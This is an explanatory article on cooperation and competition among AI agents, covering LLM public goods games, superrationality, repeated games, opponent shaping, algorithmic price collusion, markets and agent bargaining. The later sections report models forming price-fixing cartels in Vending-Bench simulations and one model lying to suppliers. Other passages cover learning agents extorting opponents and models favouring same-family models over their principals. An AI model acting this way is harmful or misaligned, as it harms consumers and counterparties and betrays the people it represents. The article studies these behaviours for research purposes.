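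Four of the five models (Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5) contributed about 20 at every risk level above zero. The fifth, Grok 4.20, usually contributed far more, and its groups kept contributing after reaching the target. Every model except GPT-5.6 Luna contributed even when the risk was zero, although this helped nobody.

Cooperation by habit can also be fragile. Qwen3-235B usually stopped contributing in the last round, so its groups almost always missed the target. Gemini agents nearly always gave exactly their share, but a single Qwen agent in a group with five of them was enough to make the group fail in 19 of 30 games.

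Huynh and colleagues then calculated which model would spread if agents copied those who earned more. When the whole population was one group of six, Qwen won, because a player who gives less than others in the same group always keeps more. At 90% risk, groups would then reach the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for a model picked at random. In a population of 30 that formed random groups of six, Gemini won at moderate and high risk.

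This finding is compatible with the collapse of large groups in Willis and colleagues' simulations, which kept the population at 512 and enlarged the groups that played together. Huynh and colleagues instead enlarged the population but kept six players in each game, so agents could copy members of more successful groups.

### The model's habits and the stated goal

Whether free-riding is a mistake depends on the agent's goal. In a single round of the public goods game with k below n, an agent told to maximise its own points should not contribute, while one told to maximise the group's total should contribute whenever k is above 1. If the prompt gives no goal, the model has to supply one.

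Neither Li and Shirado nor Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues instructed models to maximise their points. The differences they found therefore show how each model treats a game with no stated goal, not how it would act for a principal who had asked it to care about the group.

In Willis and colleagues' study, whether models were told to write selfish or collective strategies made a large difference to cooperation. Across every possible history of a four-player public goods game, selfish strategies cooperated 8–14% of the time and collective ones 39–68%. The models interpreted the collective instruction differently, with Gemini's strategies at the low end of that range and Claude's at the high end. The exact wording also mattered, since in the common-pool game strategies written to be "collective" were more like the selfish ones than like those written to be "altruistic", "benevolent" or "prosocial".

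Huynh and colleagues tested the effect of stating a goal directly. In their original prompt, they told agents that the group "must" reach its target. They removed such language in a second version, and in a third they also told each agent that only its own final payoff mattered. The table shows the average contribution, out of 40, when there was no risk.

| Model | Original prompt | Neutral wording | Own payoff as the goal |
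|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 |

For most models, stating the goal removed most of the pointless giving. But Claude and Gemini still gave about 20 when the risk was only 10%, even though giving nothing has a higher expected payoff at that risk. Strong risk aversion could explain this. Only GPT-5.6 Luna went from giving little at a 10% risk (7.7) to giving its full share at 90% (20.1).

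Telling a model to be selfish may not give it a selfish utility function. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) tested five models in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. When no payoff was above 1, all five cooperated more when given a selfish persona than when given a cooperative one. With larger payoffs, Claude and Gemini cooperated more when given the cooperative persona, although multiplying every payoff by the same positive number leaves the game unchanged.

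These studies therefore measure the model and its prompt together. A developer who wants to know whether an agent will free-ride needs to test it with the goal its principal will give it.

### Whether copies should cooperate

Willis and colleagues told the models that their opponents were independent strategies from other AI systems. But many agents will meet copies of themselves, whose choices are likely to match their own. Some theorists think this is a reason to cooperate even in a single round.

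The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning superrationality. If two perfectly rational players face the same problem, they should reach the same answer. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means they will both cooperate or both defect. Both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so both should cooperate.

Superrational players may sometimes need to randomise. *Dilemmas for Superrational Thinkers, Leading Up to a Luring Lottery* (Hofstadter, 1983) describes a puzzle in which a trillionaire tells 20 people that if exactly one of them sends a telegram, the sender will get a billion dollars. If they all reason alike, none can simply decide to be the sender. Each should send a telegram with probability 1/20, which gives a 38% chance that exactly one does.

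The usual objection is that one player's choice does not cause the other's. In the TCP game, installing the defective version saves a user one millisecond whatever the colleague does. Choosing the correct version may be evidence that a similar colleague will do the same, but it doesn't cause the colleague to do so. Causal decision theory therefore recommends defecting. Evidential decision theory, which takes into account what a choice indicates about the rest of the world, can recommend cooperating.

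Suppose a TCP user believes the colleague will make the same choice with probability q. On the evidential calculation, the correct version has an expected payoff of −q − 4(1 − q) and the defective one has −3q, so the correct version is better if q is above 2/3. On the causal calculation, the user's choice does not affect the colleague's, so the defective version is always better by 1.

The evidential argument is most persuasive for exact copies, but these are rare. As Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) note in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, exact copies would need the same underlying model, numerical precision, surrounding software and prompt. Agents that act for different principals usually have different prompts, and even identical agents can choose differently if they pick their words partly at random.

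Someone who accepts the causal objection can still think a developer should train copies to cooperate with each other. The developer's decision affects all the copies, so it is a choice between all of them cooperating and all of them defecting. But this reasoning doesn't apply to a user who controls only one agent and could gain by telling it to defect.

In theory, correlated choices could also overcome free-riding in large groups. If an agent in the public goods game expects each other player to follow its choice with probability b, its expected return on each unit it contributes, by the evidential calculation, is (k/n)(1 + b(n − 1)). With k = 2, this is more than 1 if b is above 1/3 in a group of four, or above about 0.49 in a group of 64.

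Kundu and colleagues tested how nine language models respond to such similarity. They told each model how similar it was to its partner, from 0% to 100%, and asked it to play one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o almost always defected. Recent models did the same in the CoopEval benchmark.

Six models, including Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20, always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated once similarity reached some threshold between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 Mini defected throughout, often giving the causal argument as its reason. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but never at 100%. Cooperation was much harder to achieve with more than two players.

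The models usually explained their choices in terms of their own payoffs and rarely in terms of the total for both players. Telling them about similarity therefore seems to have changed what they expected of their partner more than it changed their goals.

However, the models' choices depended little on what the similarity score measured. In another test, Kundu and colleagues told the models that the scores came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which can't predict how a partner will play. Of the five models tested, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B generally treated these scores as meaningless, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%.

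## Repeated play, cooperation and price collusion

In a single round of the TCP game, installing the defective version is the best response whatever the colleague does. If the same two users will play again, a user's choice in one round can also affect what the colleague does in later rounds. Cooperating can then be a best response, even though each user's utility function still counts only their own delay.

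Suppose that after each round the users play another with probability δ. Both follow what game theorists call a trigger strategy: install the correct version until someone installs the defective one, then install the defective one forever. A user who always cooperates expects a total payoff of

−1 − δ − δ² − … = −1/(1 − δ).

A user who defects has no delay in the current round but waits 3 milliseconds in every later one, for an expected total utility of −3δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when −1 ≥ −3δ, which means δ ≥ 1/3. If δ is ½, the expected total delay is 2 milliseconds for cooperating and 3 for defecting. If δ is ¼, it is about 1.33 milliseconds for cooperating and 1 for defecting.

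The threshold is low, since a game with δ = 1/3 lasts only 1.5 rounds on average. The threat is also credible, because once either user has defected, each expects the other to defect forever, and the best response is to defect too. For any Prisoner's Dilemma, the threshold is (c − a)/(c − d), where c is the payoff to a lone defector, a the payoff when both cooperate and d the payoff when both defect. Shoham and Leyton-Brown note that δ can also stand for patience, so an agent that is certain to play again but cares little about the future faces the same calculation.

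This reasoning holds only if the users don't know which round will be the last. If both know, neither has any reason to cooperate in the last round. Nothing they do in the second-to-last round can then affect the last, so they defect in that round too, and so on back to the first. People often cooperate in the early rounds anyway.

### Why the folk theorem predicts little

The trigger strategy is only one of infinitely many equilibria. The folk theorem describes the payoffs that equilibria of an infinitely repeated game can produce. It uses each player's minmax value, the highest payoff that player can get when the others try to keep it as low as possible. In the TCP game this value is −3, because a user whose colleague always defects can do no better than defect.

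In the version that Shoham and Leyton-Brown prove, players care about their average payoff per round. A set of average payoffs is then possible in equilibrium if it meets two conditions:

- The players can produce it by cycling through the outcomes of the one-round game in fixed proportions.
- Each player gets at least their minmax value.

The proof constructs an equilibrium in which the players follow the cycle in step. If anyone departs from it, the others hold that player to the minmax value forever, so departing gains nothing in the long run. The second condition is also necessary, because a player who expected less than the minmax value could always do better by playing a best response in each round. Similar theorems hold when players discount the future, provided δ is high enough.

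In the TCP game, permanent cooperation and permanent defection both meet the two conditions, as do many lopsided arrangements. For example, the users could alternate between rounds in which both cooperate and rounds in which only the first user defects. The first user then waits 0.5 milliseconds on average and the second waits 2.5. The second user could even cooperate alone in two rounds out of three, with both cooperating in the third, for an average wait of 3 milliseconds, the same as under permanent defection.

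Utility functions and δ are therefore not enough to predict whether the agents will cooperate, or who will gain most if they do. Repetition makes a social dilemma more like Battle of the Sexes, where agents also have to settle on one of several equilibria.

### Tit-for-tat

Permanent punishment is a harsh response to what may have been a mistake. Tit-for-tat is a milder strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit programs for two tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The first attracted 14 entries and the second 62. The game theorist Anatol Rapoport entered tit-for-tat, which won both tournaments.

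Tit-for-tat can never score more than its partner in a match, because it never defects first. It won by doing fairly well with almost every program, while harsher programs did badly against each other. The result therefore depended on which programs people entered. Tit-for-tat would have had no partner to cooperate with if every other program had always defected.

In the TCP game, a user who defects once against tit-for-tat and then returns to cooperating saves 1 millisecond now and loses 3 in the next round, so the threshold for cooperation is again δ ≥ 1/3. But if one of two tit-for-tat players installs the wrong version by accident, the other retaliates and they then take turns defecting. Each waits 2 milliseconds on average instead of 1. Strategies that sometimes forgive a defection can end this cycle.

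Tit-for-tat needs very little memory, which may help explain cooperation in games with a known ending. To reason backwards from the last round, a program must track which round it is in. Shoham and Leyton-Brown describe a result for two programs that each have a limited number of internal states. If the larger of the two limits is more than two but less than the number of rounds, it is an equilibrium for both programs to play tit-for-tat, but not for both to always defect.

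### Reputation among changing partners

Agents on the internet may rarely meet the same partner twice, but cooperation can still be worthwhile if later partners know how an agent treated earlier ones. Suppose each TCP user gets a new colleague every round, and each colleague learns of a past defection with probability q. Everyone defects against known cheats and cooperates with everyone else. A user who starts cheating waits 3 milliseconds when the new colleague knows and not at all otherwise, which averages 3q milliseconds per round after the first. Always cheating therefore has an expected total of −3qδ/(1 − δ), and cooperating is at least as good when qδ ≥ 1/3. If another round is 90% likely, cooperating is at least as good only if about 37% or more of colleagues know about the cheating.

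To punish the right people, observers need to know more than who defected. Suppose Anna defects against Ben, a known cheat. Observers who record only actions will mark her as a cheat too, and her next colleague may defect against her. She would lose 1 millisecond by cooperating with Ben, which is less than the expected loss of 3qδ from defecting. The condition that makes cooperation worthwhile would therefore also make her cooperate with cheats, and nobody would punish them.

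In 1986 Robert Sugden described a rule that avoids this problem. Under this rule, an agent loses its good standing only by defecting against someone in good standing. Observers judging Anna must therefore know Ben's standing, which depends on whom he defected against earlier. If observers have seen different parts of this history, some will regard Anna's defection as justified punishment and others will punish her for it. A reputation system also needs lasting identities, since an agent that cheats could otherwise open a new account and start again with a clean record.

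In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) review models in which a small fraction of agents that always cooperate is enough to stabilise cooperation among the rest. The benefit depends on how strongly the others copy whoever earns most. When reputations are available, agents that cooperate only with well-reputed partners can trigger large-scale cooperation. The CoopEval benchmark tests repetition and reputation alongside formal devices such as contracts.

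### Why learning agents miss cooperation

The theory so far assumes that agents already know their best responses. Agents that learn by trial and error often settle on defection even when δ is high. Each treats the other as a fixed part of its environment, and early in training the other acts more or less at random. Defecting against a partner that doesn't react saves 1 millisecond every round, so both agents learn to defect before either has learned to reciprocate.

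A small example shows the problem. In the TCP game, a user who installs the correct version waits 1 millisecond longer and saves the colleague 3, whatever the colleague does. Suppose the second user cooperates in round one with probability y. Another round follows with probability δ, and in it the first user rewards earlier cooperation by cooperating with probability x. Leaving out constants, their expected payoffs are

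V₁ = 3y − δxy for the first user,

V₂ = −y + 3δxy for the second.

Giving the reward lowers the first user's payoff by 1. If the first user treats y as fixed, its payoff therefore rises as x falls, so it learns to stop rewarding cooperation. The second user's payoff rises with y only while δx is above 1/3, so it learns to defect once x has fallen far enough.

Opponent shaping means choosing one's actions partly for their effect on what the other agent learns. Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced an influential method in 2018 called LOLA, for "learning with opponent-learning awareness". A LOLA agent assumes that its opponent is about to adjust its own strategy in the direction that most improves its payoff, by an amount that depends on a learning rate η. The agent works out how this adjustment would depend on its own strategy, and adds a term to its learning step:

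η × (∂V₁/∂y) × (∂²V₂/∂x∂y).

The second factor is how much the first agent gains if the opponent changes its strategy, and the third is how much the first agent can influence that change. For neural networks with many parameters, the same formula uses vectors and matrices. In the example, the extra term is η(3 − δx)(3δ). Suppose δ is 0.9, x and y are both 0.5, and η is 0.1. Ordinary learning has a slope of −0.45, which would lower x, but the extra term adds 0.69. The total is 0.24, so the agent learns to reward cooperation more often. Its payoffs are the same as before, but it now accounts for how its rewards affect what the opponent learns.

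Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which each agent received −1 if both cooperated and −2 if both defected. Pairs of ordinary learners averaged −1.98 per round, while pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and mostly learned something close to tit-for-tat.

However, each LOLA agent treats its opponent as an ordinary learner, which is false when two LOLA agents play each other. The method also requires knowing or estimating the opponent's strategy and learning rule, and it uses second derivatives that are hard to estimate from experience.

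More recent methods let agents discover these effects from experience. Alexander Meulemans and colleagues (2025) gave each agent a memory that covered many games, so that it could observe its opponent learning. They trained these learning-aware agents to maximise their total reward across all the games. Agents that trained only against ordinary learners learned to extort them, by making cooperation just attractive enough that the victim accepted an unequal split. When they also trained against other learning-aware agents, they learned to cooperate.

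Marissa Weis and colleagues (2026) got agents to cooperate without designating any of them as the shaper. They trained the agents against a mix of opponents, which taught them to work out during a game whom they were facing and adapt. An agent that adapts is open to extortion, because an opponent can influence what it adapts to. When all the agents tried to extort each other, the mutual pressure led them to cooperate.

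Garcia Segura and colleagues (2025) applied opponent shaping to language models. The shapers they trained exploited other learning models in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Matching Pennies, but improved the joint result in the Stag Hunt. Opponent shaping gives an agent influence, and it produces cooperation mainly when the other side has influence too.

### When cooperation harms outsiders

Two sellers who both keep their prices high are cooperating in the game-theoretic sense, and their customers pay for it. The best-known experiments on this use a market in which two firms sell similar products that each cost 1 to make. If the firms charge p₁ and p₂, the first sells

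q₁ = 100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

units per period. The 1 at the end represents customers who buy neither product. Solving for the best prices gives the following results.

| Situation | Prices | Profit per period |
|---|---|---|
| One-round Nash equilibrium | 1.47, 1.47 | 22.3, 22.3 |
| Highest joint profit | 1.92, 1.92 | 33.7, 33.7 |
| First firm undercuts | 1.66, 1.92 | 41.2, 20.0 |

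As in the TCP game, each firm gains in the short run by abandoning the arrangement that is best for both. If the firms punish any price cut by returning to the one-round equilibrium forever, high prices are an equilibrium when δ is at least (41.2 − 33.7)/(41.2 − 22.3), or about 0.39. At those prices, customers pay 31% more and buy 73 units in total instead of 94.

Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020) tested whether simple learning programs would find such an arrangement. Each firm used Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated long-run profits. The table had an entry for each of 15 possible prices after every combination of prices in the previous period. The program usually chose the price with the highest estimate, and it experimented less and less over time. The programs had no instructions about collusion and could not communicate.

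In most settings, profits ended up 70–90% of the way from the one-round equilibrium to the joint maximum. Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other cut its price in response, and both returned to high prices over the next several periods. Collusion weakened in markets with more firms, but with four firms profits still ended up 56% of the way to the joint maximum.

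These programs were unlikely to become commercial products because they typically needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle down, and a competitor who understood them could exploit them. *Institutional AI* (2026), which reviews this research, adds that the stability of such collusion depends on the timing of price changes and on what the sellers can observe. It also notes that automated repricing was already widespread on Amazon by 2016.

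### Language models as pricing agents

Language models need no such training period. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put GPT-4 in charge of each firm in the same kind of market for 300 periods. Each period, the model received its cost, its own earlier notes, and the last 100 periods of both firms' prices and its own sales and profits. It was not told the demand formula or that its competitor was a computer program, and the two agents could not exchange messages.

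The researchers compared two prompts, both of which made the user's long-run profit the top priority. The first added a reminder to avoid actions that undermine profitability. The second added encouragement to explore and a note that pricing below a competitor usually increases sales volume. They did 21 runs with each prompt. Both prompts led to prices and profits above the one-round equilibrium, but the first led to much higher prices and to profits close to the joint maximum. Two firms could therefore give their agents the same goal and still get different levels of competition because of a sentence in the prompt that seems harmless.

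To find out why, Fish and colleagues split the agents' plans into 88,419 sentences. Of these, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. About 60% of the 221 came from agents with the first prompt. The researchers then reset the simulations to earlier points and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence such as "Try to avoid drastic drops in our price to prevent a price war". The agents set substantially higher prices than in the original runs.

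The prices showed a pattern of reward and punishment. When a competitor lowered or raised its price, an agent on average did the same, and the effect faded over several periods. Both responses were stronger under the first prompt. In a version from August 2026, Fish and colleagues also report that the results hold for GPT-5.2 and that similar behaviour appears in auctions.

Sellers can also restrict competition by dividing a market between them. *Institutional AI* describes a 2024 experiment in which language-model firms with lasting memory chose how much of several goods to produce. They came to specialise in different goods, again without communicating. It also cites Affonso (2026) on collusion in which a platform and its sellers independently learned complementary ways to exploit the biases of shopping agents.

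### Cartels in a vending-machine business

Agents that can send messages can coordinate through them as well as through prices. *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents* describes trading simulations in which each agent's only goal was to maximise its total profit, and agents could use an optional chat channel. Models from every major developer used the channel to form cartels and set minimum prices. One agent proposed that everyone ask 63 in the next cycle, arguing that with "no undercutting" the market would clear at the highest bid.

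The company Andon Labs has followed such behaviour across several generations of models. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, and its score is its final bank balance. In the Arena version, several models run competing machines at the same location. They can email each other, so they can propose a cartel as well as compete on price.

In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 played in the Arena against Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and was the only one of the three to initiate price collusion, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. Claude Opus 4.6 had coordinated prices in an earlier round, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in nine of 12 runs, compared with four of 12 for Opus 4.8.

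The newest results show that two versions of a model can differ greatly in their willingness to collude. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. None of the three models in the title colluded in four games against each other. GPT-6 Sol finished with an average of $10,530, Opus 5.5 with $8,094 and Grok 4.7 with $7,930.

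Opus 5.5 also earned less than Opus 5 when each ran a business alone ($9,235 against $11,182). Refusing to join cartels cannot explain that gap, because a model running alone has no competitors to collude with. Opus 5.5 still lied to suppliers, so it had not become honest in general. In one case, it claimed to be already paying a discounted price that it had requested and been refused.

### Whether high prices amount to collusion

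Part of the dispute is about what "collusion" means. The American Antitrust Institute (2025) notes that "algorithmic collusion" refers to several overlapping ways in which pricing algorithms can weaken competition. Fish and colleagues use a broad definition that covers any case where learning algorithms produce prices above the competitive level without being designed to. An email that proposes a minimum price is collusion under almost any definition. Two agents that never communicate but expect retaliation are a harder case, because competition law has traditionally focused on agreements.

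Critics also argue that high prices may come from poor learning. A program that hasn't learned how profitable undercutting its competitor would be will keep its price high without any threat of punishment. John Asker and colleagues (2023) found that giving Q-learning programs the information that lower prices sell more could change their prices substantially. Fish and colleagues reply that their high-pricing agents already had this information, since they consistently answered correctly when asked about it.

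That reply rules out one kind of ignorance, but some of the agents charged more than even a monopolist would. Such prices reduce the sellers' profits, so successful collusion can't be the whole explanation. The inserted sentences show that worrying about a price war raises prices, but not how much of the original increase came from that worry, which appeared in only about one planning sentence in 400.

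A third objection is that the markets studied are artificial. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that most studies use identical or nearly identical agents, while real firms use different models, private prompts and unequal information. These differences may make it harder for an agent to anticipate a competitor's response. Fish and colleagues, however, report that their results held despite differences between the pricing agents, uneven demand and random noise. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) studies markets where sellers use different language models. The Vending-Bench cartels also formed among different models, although those models could write to each other.

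The instructions may also matter. BusinessDay reports that Claude Opus 4.6 was told to do "whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance, which a model could read as permission to break rules. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson argued that an ordinary business objective can make unacceptable strategies attractive without any instruction to misbehave. The results from the plainer prompts in Fish and colleagues' study support his argument, but only for high prices. The contrast between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 suggests that a profit goal doesn't make cartels inevitable, though the two models faced different opponents.

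Simulations cannot show how often real firms' software colludes. Adams and colleagues (2026), cited by Fish and colleagues, found that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing, but a firm could also raise its markup by learning more about its customers. A study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and colleagues (2024) gives stronger evidence of collusion, although the researchers had to infer from pricing patterns which stations had adopted algorithms. Where two stations competed, margins rose only when both had adopted one. Better information about customers should have raised margins for a single adopter too, so weaker competition is the more likely cause.

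## Markets and competitive equilibrium

Each seller in those pricing experiments could move the market by changing its own price. In a market with many small traders, nobody can, so an agent only has to decide how much to buy or sell at the prices it sees. A competitive equilibrium is a set of prices and purchases that meets two conditions:

- Every agent buys the bundle of goods it likes best among those it can afford. Its budget is the market value of whatever it starts with.
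- For every good, the amounts that agents want add up to the amount available.

Suppose two software agents each hold 8 units of compute and 8 units of storage. One trains models and mostly needs compute. The other keeps an archive and mostly needs storage. With x units of compute and y of storage, their utilities are

- training agent: x^0.75 y^0.25
- archive agent: x^0.25 y^0.75.

Without trade, each agent has a utility of 8. The training agent would give up to three times as much storage in exchange for a small amount of compute. The archive agent would give up a small amount of compute for a third as much storage. Both would therefore gain from a small trade at any exchange rate between these two.

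To find the equilibrium rate, let storage cost 1 and compute cost p, so that each agent's holdings are worth 8p + 8. At an agent's best bundle, the last bit of money spent on compute adds as much utility as the last bit spent on storage. For the training agent this means 3y/x = p, so it spends three times as much on compute as on storage, while the archive agent does the reverse. Together they spend three quarters of one budget and one quarter of the other on compute, a total of 8p + 8, which buys (8p + 8)/p units. The agents have 16 units of compute between them, so p must be 1.

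At equal prices, each agent has 16 to spend. The training agent gets 12 units of compute and 4 of storage, and the archive agent gets 4 of compute and 12 of storage. Each agent's utility rises from 8 to about 9.12. If compute cost 2 instead, the agents would want only 12 of the 16 units of compute but 24 units of storage, so the price of compute would have to fall.

If both agents trained models, compute would cost three times as much as storage at equilibrium, and neither would trade. The gain in the example therefore comes entirely from the difference between the two utility functions. Agents with the same utility function can still gain from trade if they start with different resources, or if they start with the same resources but each prefers to specialise. For example, if each agent can use only one resource at a time, its utility is the larger of x and y. One agent can then take all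 the compute and the other all the storage, which raises each agent's utility from 8 to 16.

### The first welfare theorem

In 1951, Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu each published a general proof that, under certain conditions, every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient. Economists call this result the first welfare theorem.

No other way of dividing the goods can make one agent better off than at equilibrium without making another worse off. Suppose one did. At the equilibrium prices, the agent that gains could not have afforded its new bundle, or it would have bought it. Every other agent's new bundle must cost at least as much as its old one, because otherwise that agent could have bought it, spent the change on something extra, and ended up better off than it was. The new bundles would then cost more in total than all the goods in the market are worth, which is impossible because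 they contain only those goods.

The proof relies on several conditions:

- Agents take prices as given.
- Everything that affects an agent has a market and a price.
- Each agent cares only about its own bundle.
- An agent can always improve its bundle by spending a little more.
- Agents know what they are buying and choose what is best for them.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that an equilibrium exists. For example, there is none for three of the agents that can use only one resource at a time if each starts with 8 units of both. At equal prices, each agent wants 16 units of one resource, so total demand for a resource is always a multiple of 16 and can't equal the 24 units available. At unequal prices, all three want only the cheaper resource.

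The theorem also does not guarantee a fair result, because Pareto efficiency does not depend on how well off each agent was to begin with. If the training agent had owned everything from the start, leaving it with everything would be an equilibrium. Equal budgets do give one kind of fairness, in that neither agent in the example would rather have the other's bundle. Both bundles cost 16, so either agent could have bought the other's.

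### Agents that care about others

The condition that each agent cares only about its own bundle is easy to miss, because economists often call it "self-interest". It is much narrower than self-interest in Shoham and Leyton-Brown's sense, which allows an agent to care about anything.

For example, suppose two agents have $10 each and a stranger has nothing. Each agent's utility is the money it keeps plus 0.6 for every dollar the stranger receives. An agent that gives $1 loses 1 and gains 0.6, so neither gives. But if both gave $1, the stranger would receive $2, and each agent would lose 1 and gain 1.2. All three would be better off, so the outcome without gifts is not Pareto efficient. The agents are playing the public goods game with k = 1.2.

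Two selfish agents would also give nothing, but for them that outcome is efficient because any gift would leave the giver worse off. Everyone holds the same money in both cases, but the caring agents want something that neither can buy efficiently alone, since each benefits from the other's gift without paying for it.

Concern for others doesn't always cause this problem. If the training and archive agents each valued the other's payoff half as much as their own, the trade to (12, 4) and (4, 12) would still be efficient. This trade gives the highest possible total of the two payoffs, so no other division could raise both agents' new utilities.

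Current AI models may have some concern of this kind. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) found that five models, observed in seven settings, often acted as if they cared about the welfare of the models they dealt with, Claude Opus 4.8 most of all. Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more regard for models from their own family than for other models. In a market, a purchasing agent with this tendency might give a better deal to a seller using the same company's model, at its principal's expense. However, Opus 4.8 showed less regard when helping meant giving up more, so the effect might be weaker where money is at stake. Cassel and colleagues also caution that they measured behaviour, which may have causes other than concern.

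### Traders that can set the price

With only two agents in the market, neither has much reason to take the price as given. Suppose the training agent can announce a price for compute and the archive agent then trades as much as it likes at that price. At a lower price, the training agent pays less per unit of compute, but the archive agent sells less of it. The training agent does best by announcing a price of 5/7.

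| | Training agent: compute, storage | Training agent: utility | Archive agent: compute, storage | Archive agent: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 8, 8 | 8.00 | 8, 8 | 8.00 |
| Competitive equilibrium | 12, 4 | 9.12 | 4, 12 | 9.12 |
| Training agent sets the price | 11.2, 5.7 | 9.47 | 4.8, 10.3 | 8.50 |

Setting the price gives the training agent a larger share of a smaller total gain. The result is also inefficient, because if the agents then swapped one more unit of storage for one more unit of compute, their utilities would rise to about 9.62 and 8.60. The training agent doesn't buy more compute because it would have to offer a higher price on all of it.

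Competition can remove traders' power over prices even when there are few of them. *Competition with indivisibilities and few traders* analyses a market where buyers and sellers send prices and quantities to a clearing house, which arranges the trades. Under certain conditions, the Nash equilibria match the competitive equilibrium with as few as four traders. The study also tests this prediction in the laboratory. Unless the sellers collude, a seller who asks for more than the competitive price loses the sale if someone else will sell for less.

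### Costs without a price

A market can also fail because something that matters to the agents has no price. In Pigou's example, every driver takes the narrow road, although the average journey would be shorter if half took the wide one. Each driver on the narrow road slows down the others and pays nothing for it.

A toll can charge drivers for the delay they cause others. When a fraction x of the drivers use the narrow road, their combined travel time is x × x. One more driver adds 2x to this total: x for that driver's own journey and x in delay to everybody else. If the toll is worth x hours of a driver's time, the journey and toll together are equivalent to 2x hours. The wide road takes 1 hour, so the drivers split evenly, which minimizes total travel time.

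The toll removes the waste, but at first the gain goes to whoever collects the toll. Drivers on the narrow road now spend half an hour driving and pay a toll worth another half hour, so everyone still gives up the equivalent of an hour. Sharing the revenue equally among all the drivers would leave each of them the equivalent of 15 minutes better off than before the toll.

### Market-oriented programming

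In 1993 the computer scientist Michael Wellman used prices in this way to coordinate software, an approach he called market-oriented programming. A designer turns a problem of dividing up resources into an artificial economy of agents that buy and sell, and uses the competitive equilibrium as the solution.

Wellman's system, named WALRAS after the economist Léon Walras, runs a separate auction for each good. The steps are:

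1. Each agent tells an auction how much of its good it would buy or sell at every possible price, assuming that the prices of other goods stay as they are.
2. The auction finds the price at which demand equals supply.
3. The new price changes what agents want in other auctions, so they send those auctions new bids.
4. The process continues until prices stop changing.

Prices settle if the goods are substitutes, meaning that raising one good's price never reduces demand for another, but they may never settle if some goods are useful only together.

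Wellman applied the system to shipping cargo across a network where heavier traffic raises costs. When shippers shared the cost of each link in proportion to their use of it, they overloaded some links, much like Pigou's drivers. Wellman then added carriers, agents that each ran a link and sold space on it for profit. Their prices reflected the cost of additional traffic, which led the shippers to choose the cheapest plan for the whole network.

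Wellman designed all these programs and could have given them a common goal. He made them self-interested because an agent that pursues its own profit needs to know only its own situation and the current prices, so no central program has to collect everyone's information. He could also program them to take prices as given. Agents with different owners may not do so, and they may report dishonestly to an auction, which is a problem the auction's rules have to address.

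### Agents that bargain for people

In the late 1990s, Chavez, Dreilinger and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab tested a market of separately owned software agents. About 200 people bought and sold through the agents over six hours, using a system called Kasbah. The agents bargained by simple rules. A seller chose a starting price, a minimum price, a deadline and a price curve, and the agent lowered its price along that curve over time.

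Language models can bargain in ordinary conversation. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees at the company's San Francisco office let Claude agents trade their belongings for them. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. The agents, each with $100 to spend, then posted offers and negotiated on Slack. They could not consult the people they represented, even before closing a deal.

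Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once and told participants only at the end which one would decide the real exchanges. In two versions, including the real one, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

The agents in the real market made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the ratings averaged about 4, the neutral point.

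In the mixed markets, people represented by Opus did better on most measures. They completed about two more deals each than people represented by Haiku. Anthropic compared prices for 161 items that sold in at least two of the four markets. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are sizeable because the average price was about $20. In one case, a seller's broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku represented the seller and $65 when Opus did.

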